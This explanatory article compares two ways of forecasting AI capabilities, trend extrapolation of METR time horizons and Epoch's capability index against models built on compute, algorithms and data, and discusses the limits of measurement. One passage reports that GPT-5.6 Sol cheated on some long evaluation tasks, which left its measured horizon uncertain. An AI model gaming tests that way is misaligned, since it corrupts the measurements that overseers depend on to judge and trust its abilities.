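# Forecasting AI capabilities: one continuous trend or several combined drivers

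## What are the two ways of modelling AI progress?

Forecasting AI capabilities is the work of estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of skill. Forecasters go about it in two main ways. A series model takes one measured record of past results and extends it through time, without modelling what caused it. A driver model starts from the causes, chiefly computing power, algorithms, data and the policies that govern them, and derives capability from those. (Researchers also call an AI system a "model", so a forecasting model is often a model of models.)

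OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, shows the difference between the two ways of modelling progress. It is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with the earlier GPT-4o on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

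A series model forecasts AI progress by extending the trend in past scores, so it uses only the date and score of a system such as OpenAI's o1, not how OpenAI built it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, keeps an index that gives each AI model one overall score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led that index in June 2024 with 130.0. In September, an early version of o1 called o1-preview scored 135.8, and a smaller version called o1-mini scored 136.6. The finished o1 reached 142.7 in December. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year.

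Someone who studies drivers would focus on how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI started with a strong base model pretrained on a great deal of text, trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and gave it extra computing when answering. OpenAI published two charts showing that accuracy rose with the computing used for reinforcement learning and with the computing used for answering. The company added that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from the limits on ordinary pretraining. That remark matters more for a driver model than the exam result does, because it bears on how much further the inputs can be scaled up.

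### What forecasters measure

Capability means what a system can do when given a task and a fair chance at it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful only for a while because, as Epoch AI points out, models of quite different ability get similar scores near 0% and near 100%.

One way round this is to grade tasks by how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Their employer METR, which evaluates advanced AI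 systems, keeps the measurements up to date.

An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unattended, as people often think. The AI usually finishes a task much faster than a human does. It also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

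The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which o1 was a dot, pools many benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the idea behind it. They assume that model *m* scores on benchmark *b* according to

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as enough other models link the benchmarks.

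The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which handles uncertainty more carefully, but its *Methodology* still lists model capability and benchmark difficulty among the quantities to estimate.

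A single number loses some information, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, the institute tested six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard it sets for employees.

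Training compute is the number of computer operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute developers need to reach a given capability, so if a new method gets last year's result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A reasoning model, of which the o1 family was the first, is trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

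Most of these quantities grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-minute horizon would grow to more than 68 hours in seven years. On an ordinary axis, the first four of those years would look almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady doubling makes a straight line. Its slope shows the growth rate, and it bends when the rate changes. The ECI's trend is roughly straight on an ordinary axis, because equal gains in points already correspond to approximately equal multiples of the time horizon.

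Logarithms also turn products into sums. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

### The two equations

The plainest series model is a straight line:

y(t) = a + bt + error

The quantity y is an ECI score or the logarithm of a time horizon, t is the date, a is the level at the start and b is the gain per year. The error term covers how far individual releases fall above or below the line. A forecaster needs only a list of release dates and scores to fit the line. The list should be long, but for AI it is rather short.

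One can use the fitted line to estimate when scores will reach some threshold, or to check whether a new release lies above the trend. On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the line three years to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of about 17 weeks. They called this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The slope b combines the effects of everything that raised scores over the period, so extending the line assumes that these factors together will keep raising scores at the same rate.

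A driver model unties the bundle:

capability = F(training compute × algorithmic efficiency, data)

Policy acts on the inputs. An export control on chips, for instance, slows the growth of training compute, which in turn changes capability. The function F gives the level of capability that results from a given set of inputs, and the forecaster has to choose this function.

Suppose, as an invented example with data held fixed, that each doubling of effective compute adds two points of capability, training compute doubles twice a year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year. Effective compute then doubles three times a year, so capability rises in a straight line by six points a year, and a series model fitted to this history would match it exactly. If a chip shortage then halves the growth rate of training compute, effective compute doubles only twice a year and progress falls to four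 points a year. The series model still predicts six, and its forecasts will stay too high until enough disappointing releases have lowered the fitted trend.

Only the driver model can include the chip shortage as an input, which is the main argument for the extra work it takes. The accuracy of its forecast still depends on its assumptions. In the example, algorithms keep improving at the old pace despite the shortage, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new algorithms. If the growth of algorithmic efficiency also halves, progress falls to three points a year.

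A driver model also needs more data than a trend model does. It requires the training compute of past models, an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can measure directly, and some account of training data. It then needs a forecast for each of these. Unless the modeller has a theory of chip production or research budgets, the forecast of compute is likely to be a trend line, so the modeller is still extrapolating a trend, but in compute rather than in capabilities.

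Reasoning models are hard to fit into the formula because the compute that a model such as o1 uses to answer a question is not part of its training compute. A modeller can add it to F as a separate input, or can count the benefit as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, since the same training run now yields a more capable system. These choices can lead to different forecasts, because longer thinking costs money on every question, whereas a better training method costs nothing extra once someone has found it.

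Driver models leave plenty of room for judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a large one, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, against eight in METR's own alternative. One parameter in the larger model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the arrival of an AI able to do all of a project's coding from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes only some of the parameter values as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. Extrapolating a straight line requires fewer guesses, but it still relies on the big assumption that nothing important will change.

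### Three things that get called a jump

A jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. By this definition, o1 looks like a jump. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improve by six points a year. At that rate, the best score should have risen from 130.0 in June 2024 to about 131.4 by the day OpenAI announced o1, but o1-mini scored 136.6. The five-point gap corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Its size is uncertain because the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, but even the low end is above the trend's prediction.

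What the gap means for later years depends on which of three things happened. The invented figures below show six releases at equal intervals.

| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump (points) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| Level shift (points) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| Slope change (points) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 109 | 114 | 119 |
| Artefact of the measure (benchmark score, %) | 1 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 99 |

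In a level shift, the score jumps at the fourth release and then resumes rising at the old rate of two points per release. In a slope change, the rate itself rises, here to five points per release, and stays there. The level shift looks larger at the fourth release, 112 against 109, but the slope change has overtaken it by the sixth. If an important threshold lies at 130 points, the series reaches it at the sixteenth release with neither change, at the thirteenth with the level shift, and at the ninth with the slope change.

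The bottom row shows the same six models as the top row, scored on a benchmark of difficulty 105 using Ho and colleagues' formula with α set to 1. Capability rises by two points with each release, but anyone who saw only this row would report a breakthrough. The score barely changes between the first two models, then rises by 22 percentage points with the third and 46 with the fourth, and levels off near the top by the sixth.

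Other artefacts can change an AI system's score without any change in the system itself. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizons, and ECI scores can shift slightly when new results come in, even for a model with no new data of its own. Since May, METR has also warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks can't support measurements that high.

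Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found signs of both a level shift and a slope change for o1 and its successors on three of four measures. Not everyone accepts this reading.

Continuous progress can still be fast. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year without any jumps. Some smooth curves grow even faster. A hyperbola, one of the shapes Epoch AI tried fitting to the data, approaches infinity at a finite date. Smoothness also doesn't distinguish the two kinds of forecast, because the invented driver model above produced a straight line and a series model can include a break.

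### Who leans which way

Most working forecasts mix the two. The AI Futures Project leans towards drivers, but its model starts by extending METR's time-horizon trend. It then adjusts the trend downwards if growth in compute, labour or other inputs slows, and upwards if AI speeds up AI research or if doublings get easier at longer horizons. It is a simulation model, meaning a driver model that runs forward in time, and it feeds AI's own effect on research back into the forecast. Even so, the group thinks it reasonable to extend the straight line without these adjustments for at least the next few years.

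On the other side, Joel Becker argues in *Straight lines on graphs* that AI progress is remarkably regular, and that events tend to change the minds of people who doubt this. Becker, a co-author of the time-horizon paper, starts from the belief that AI's skills in areas as different as writing and competitive programming are at very different levels but improve at similar rates. He is sceptical that reinforcement learning caused the apparent bend in METR's trend around 2024, and lists luck among the alternative explanations because the trend rests on only about 20 effective data points. But Becker has also written a driver model, with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, in which slower compute growth can cause substantial delays. He now leans towards thinking that progress is fast enough to reach remarkable milestones before any such slowdown has much effect.

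## How is progress forecast as one continuous series?

To build the line that Becker trusts, METR first turns each AI model's successes and failures into a time horizon, then fits a straight line to the horizons by release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method would work just as well on models that never improved, so it does not assume the exponential growth that METR found.

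### From test results to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues began by working out how long people take to do each of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. In one 56-minute task, a programmer writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Skilled people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't change much. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

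Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the marks:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the marks. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the curve gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

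In practice the curve is rather flat. With logarithms to base 2, a difference of one means a doubling of task length. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would then succeed 65% of the time on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 12 minutes or less. This is close to the result of Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days, so requiring 80% reliability gives the same trend about 16 months later.

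The last step is an ordinary regression of log h on release date. Kwa and colleagues reran the calculation 10,000 times on randomly redrawn tasks and runs, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon. If the suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up together, which raises the line without changing its slope.

To forecast, they extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of a person's working time. New employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as they do. The central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the 2024–2025 models moved the central estimate to 2027, but they had little confidence in that date because it was based on just seven frontier models.

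### A line through many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues derive their trend line from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without timing people on tasks. They fit the formula behind the ECI to these scores, estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. In this formula, a score depends on the gap between capability and difficulty.

The formula doesn't determine a unique scale. Adding one to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the differences matter, and stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes in proportion has no effect either. So they fixed WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at difficulty 0 and slope 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

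On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts similar scores for them on WinoGrande, 83% and 93%, but very different scores, 5% and 90%, on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 5. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks lets the fit compare models that no single test could separate. But few models score well on the hardest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

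For the forecast they kept only models that were the best available at release. Their line, rising by 0.55 units a year, reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028. (They also use the scale to estimate algorithmic progress and to look for accelerations, but the forecast needs only capabilities and dates.) To convert this into a time horizon, they fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had timed and checked it on the rest:

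horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's estimated horizon is about three hours. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so small errors in capability become large errors in hours. The forecast of 17 weeks has a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. If GPT-5's 2.65 rises for three years at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, the two ends of the slope's interval, the formula gives 2.6 or 30 such weeks, which are exactly the published limits. A calendar week has almost the same number of hours as METR's working month, so 17 weeks means roughly 17 months of one person's work. The match also suggests that the interval covers only uncertainty about the slope and leaves out any error in the conversion, which Ho and colleagues fitted to horizons of a few hours and then applied to thousands of hours. The middle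 figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce, since the formula gives 11 weeks at 4.4 units.

### Five doublings to a working month

Much of a series forecast depends on its starting point. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when AI will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR (2026) estimated that model's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, in Time Horizon 1.1, the January revision of its test suite. A horizon of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, so reaching it would take almost exactly five doublings. METR published three doubling times with the revision, each based on a different period of the record.

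| Models used | Doubling time (days) | 167 hours, from 320 minutes | From 170 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | July 2028 | January 2029 | December 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | September 2027 | January 2028 | April 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | February 2027 | April 2027 | October 2026 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date by 17 months. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon moves it by about half a year in either direction at the slow rate, and by less at the fast rate. All these figures predate METR's March correction to its horizons.

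The long window has more data and covers both slow and fast periods. The short window is better if the pace changed in 2024, because the data from older models would then reflect a process that has ended. A forecaster can't determine from the dates and horizons how long the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January revision, predicts that the fast rate will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company can expand a small item in its budget much faster than it can expand the whole budget. This argument may well be right, but it is about drivers, so a forecaster who uses it to choose a window is no longer relying on the series alone.

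Showing both lines is a reasonable solution. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and extends both to horizons of a day, a week, a month and a year of work. It resamples the set of models 10,000 times to get a band around each line, and warns that the bands don't include uncertainty in METR's tasks.

A more recent estimate covers a still shorter period. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports what it found in November. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One year of data from one company is too little to extrapolate very far.

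### How error grows with distance

Extending a regression line makes the future look tidier than it is. The regression treats each model as a separate miss above or below a fixed line, so a lucky year leaves no trace on the next one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity and μ is the average change in y per year. Each year's change is added to the previous year's value, so shocks accumulate. The forecast of y for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average yearly change over the last m years.

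This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after τ years their variances add up to s²τ, where s is the typical size of one year's shock. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it averages only m noisy changes. Its variance is s²/m, and since the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, the error it causes has a variance of s²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = s² × (τ + τ²/m)

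The two parts are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that point, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, most of the error comes from not knowing the rate. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction for having to estimate s as well, which matters mainly when m is small.)

Suppose, for example, that the time horizon doubles twice a year on average, give or take one doubling. The central forecast for three years ahead is then a 64-fold increase. With six years of data, the standard error is 2.1 doublings, which gives a range from about 15-fold to 280-fold. If the forecaster discards older models and keeps only two years of data, the standard error rises to 2.7 doublings and the range widens to about 10-fold to 430-fold, even if there was good reason to discard them.

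Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they fitted the drift to the previous five changes and forecast every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula matched once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

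Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts were more accurate with longer windows of past data, up to 16 years, the longest they present. That supports using METR's full series rather than its fast recent one, but the comparison with AI is limited by how they chose their technologies. They kept those whose whole record showed significant improvement and dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Forecasters in the past couldn't have made that selection, because it depended on later data. They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, fell by a little over half each year, whereas METR's horizon grows more than threefold a year even at the slow rate. Dollars and hours of human work are different units, but the pattern suggests wide intervals for AI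 forecasts.

Adding a driver doesn't necessarily reduce forecast errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### What the tasks measure

A time horizon depends on the tasks as well as on the AI. METR's January revision expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The AI models were the same, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the horizon estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty.

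The full-series figure barely changed, but this isn't strong evidence that it is reliable, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The early end of the line still uses their old horizons.

The measured doubling time depends on the tasks used. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker and the trend steeper. They also tested models on some of METR's own coding jobs, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a horizon of an hour by a newcomer's time may be only a few minutes by the time of someone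 who knows the project.

The time a task takes humans isn't an even measure of its difficulty for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. METR's fit since 2024 starts partway through that range, so some of the fast rate may reflect gains that were easier to make. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

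The human task times are also uncertain. METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid set of timed attempts for them, and people have completed timed runs for only five of the 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by eight months at the slow rate, or three and a half months at the fast one.

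The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

All of the original tasks are scored automatically. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes, so the series may track the kind of work on which AI improves fastest. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by rating their longer tasks for messiness, such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace. This is useful evidence about the slope, though even the messy tasks were scored automatically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is improving more slowly on real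 work. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of research task that its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

### The ceiling above 16 hours

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes nearly every task in the suite, METR can't tell where its success rate falls, and its horizon could be almost any large number. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

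OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the longest tasks, which made its time horizon hard to measure. METR's report of June 2026 gave three estimates: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, which is nearly the whole distance from Opus 4.5 to a working month of 167 hours. Only the highest estimate puts AI past that mark.

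*The Customer Is the Builder* follows its data source's rule and omits every model with a time horizon above 16 hours. This keeps bad measurements out, but it also removes models because they scored high, which tends to flatten the fitted trend.

METR's plot stopped at Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a title that continues with the caveat that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations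 for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks should raise the ceiling on measurable horizons, but they also change what the series measures. A much smaller change of tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so a forecaster who joins the new horizons to the old ones could mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in AI.

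## How much do compute, algorithms and data each contribute?

A driver model also needs a measure of capability, so any problems with METR's tasks affect it too. It must also estimate how much each input contributed to past progress. Compute is the easiest input to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Better hardware explains only part of that growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5x a year, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 must have come from higher spending.

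Algorithms and data have no natural unit. Researchers therefore ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect.

### From scaling laws to effective compute

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources that went into training it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a language model named Chinchilla:

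L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

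Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. With four times the compute, a developer would therefore double both the parameters and the text.

The Chinchilla formula describes a single training method. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) adapted it to methods that improve over time by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so that each parameter and each word counts for more in later models. Suppose better methods make parameters 1.5 times as useful and text twice as useful. A training run of the same size then performs as well as one using the old methods with three times the compute, so its effective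 compute has tripled.

### The accounting identity

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so Ho and colleagues (2025) used the capability scores from their Rosetta Stone paper instead. (Anson Ho is the first author of both papers, so the year tells them apart.) They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the sensitivity of capability to compute, and b is the quality of the training method. If b rises only because of algorithmic efficiency, its yearly rise equals k times the growth of that efficiency. The yearly change in capability is then

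growth in capability = k × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

On the right-hand side, growth means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so fivefold growth counts as ln 5, or 1.61.

Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Compute and methods improved together across the historical record, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and found an average k of 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln(training compute) from each leading model's capability to get its b. Across these leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

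Compute growing fivefold a year therefore adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add 0.297. The two contributions are nearly equal, and their sum of 0.57 is close to the observed growth of 0.55. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and exponentiating the result gives a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 6x a year.

The split depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The table repeats the calculation for each LLaMA generation. It uses the published efficiency gains, which differ slightly from those calculated with the rounded values of k and b.

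| Models used to estimate k | k | Added by compute | Rise in b | Sum | Compute's share | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three generations | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 48% | 6x |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 49% | 5x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 55% | 4x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 33% | 20x |

Including LLaMA 3.1 lowers compute's estimated share from about half to a third. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that generation's low k, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The sum hardly changes, because any progress not attributed to compute through k is counted in b. Its close match with 0.55 is therefore no evidence that the split is right. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing fivefold can ignore the problem, but one who expects it to stop growing would predict anywhere from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year,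 depending on the split.

In an older calculation, Ho and colleagues (2024) found a larger role for compute. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. In the Chinchilla formula, the amount that one factor adds depends on which others are already in place, so they used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

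### What ends up in b

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this way of measuring algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. Economists often call the residual "technology", though it includes everything they didn't measure. Likewise, b rises when a developer finds a better algorithm, but also when the developer filters its training text more carefully, adds later stages of training, or lets the model think for longer before answering.

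OpenAI's models show how large these extras can be. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On the Rosetta scale, GPT-5 is 0.88 units above GPT-4o. If SemiAnalysis is right, counting only pretraining compute, as most public data do, would attribute none of this gain to compute. With k at 0.168, the whole gain would count as a nearly 190-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, even though OpenAI spent a lot of extra compute on reinforcement learning and on answering questions.

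### Why the estimates range from 3x to 60x

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of nearly 3x a year from pretraining alone. The 2025 figure of 6x comes from benchmark scores and includes some of the gains from later training. It ranges from 1x to 50x across the LLaMA generations.

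Aaron Scher's figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) are much higher, but they measure something different, namely how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a dozen or so scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher took the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute by release date. The median line falls by 16x a year, and his weighted average falls by about 60x. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

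Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can train on the leader's output and already knows that the goal is within reach. Catching up also looks faster when the leading model used more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. One reader objected that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x.

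In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He intends the estimate to cover all training, including the later stages, for which there is too little public data to show a trend.

The accounting identity gives a rough check on these rates. The last column below shows how fast capability would grow if compute grew fivefold a year and k were 0.168.

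| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | Implied growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 0.57 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10x | All training | 0.66 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 0.74 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 0.96 |

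Rates from 3x to 10x fit the observed growth (interval 0.45 to 0.67 units a year), but the catch-up rates are too high. The best models improved faster after April 2024, by 0.69 units a year, but even that growth is consistent with a rate of only about 12x at most. The catch-up rates would nearly fit if k were as low as the value estimated from LLaMA 3.1. Otherwise they are unsuitable for forecasting the leading models, though they are the right kind of number for predicting how soon smaller developers can copy a capability.

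Similar estimates can also mislead if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all give figures of about 3x or 4x a year, but one of those figures is for the fall in the price of running AI models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, rather than the fall in the compute needed to train them.

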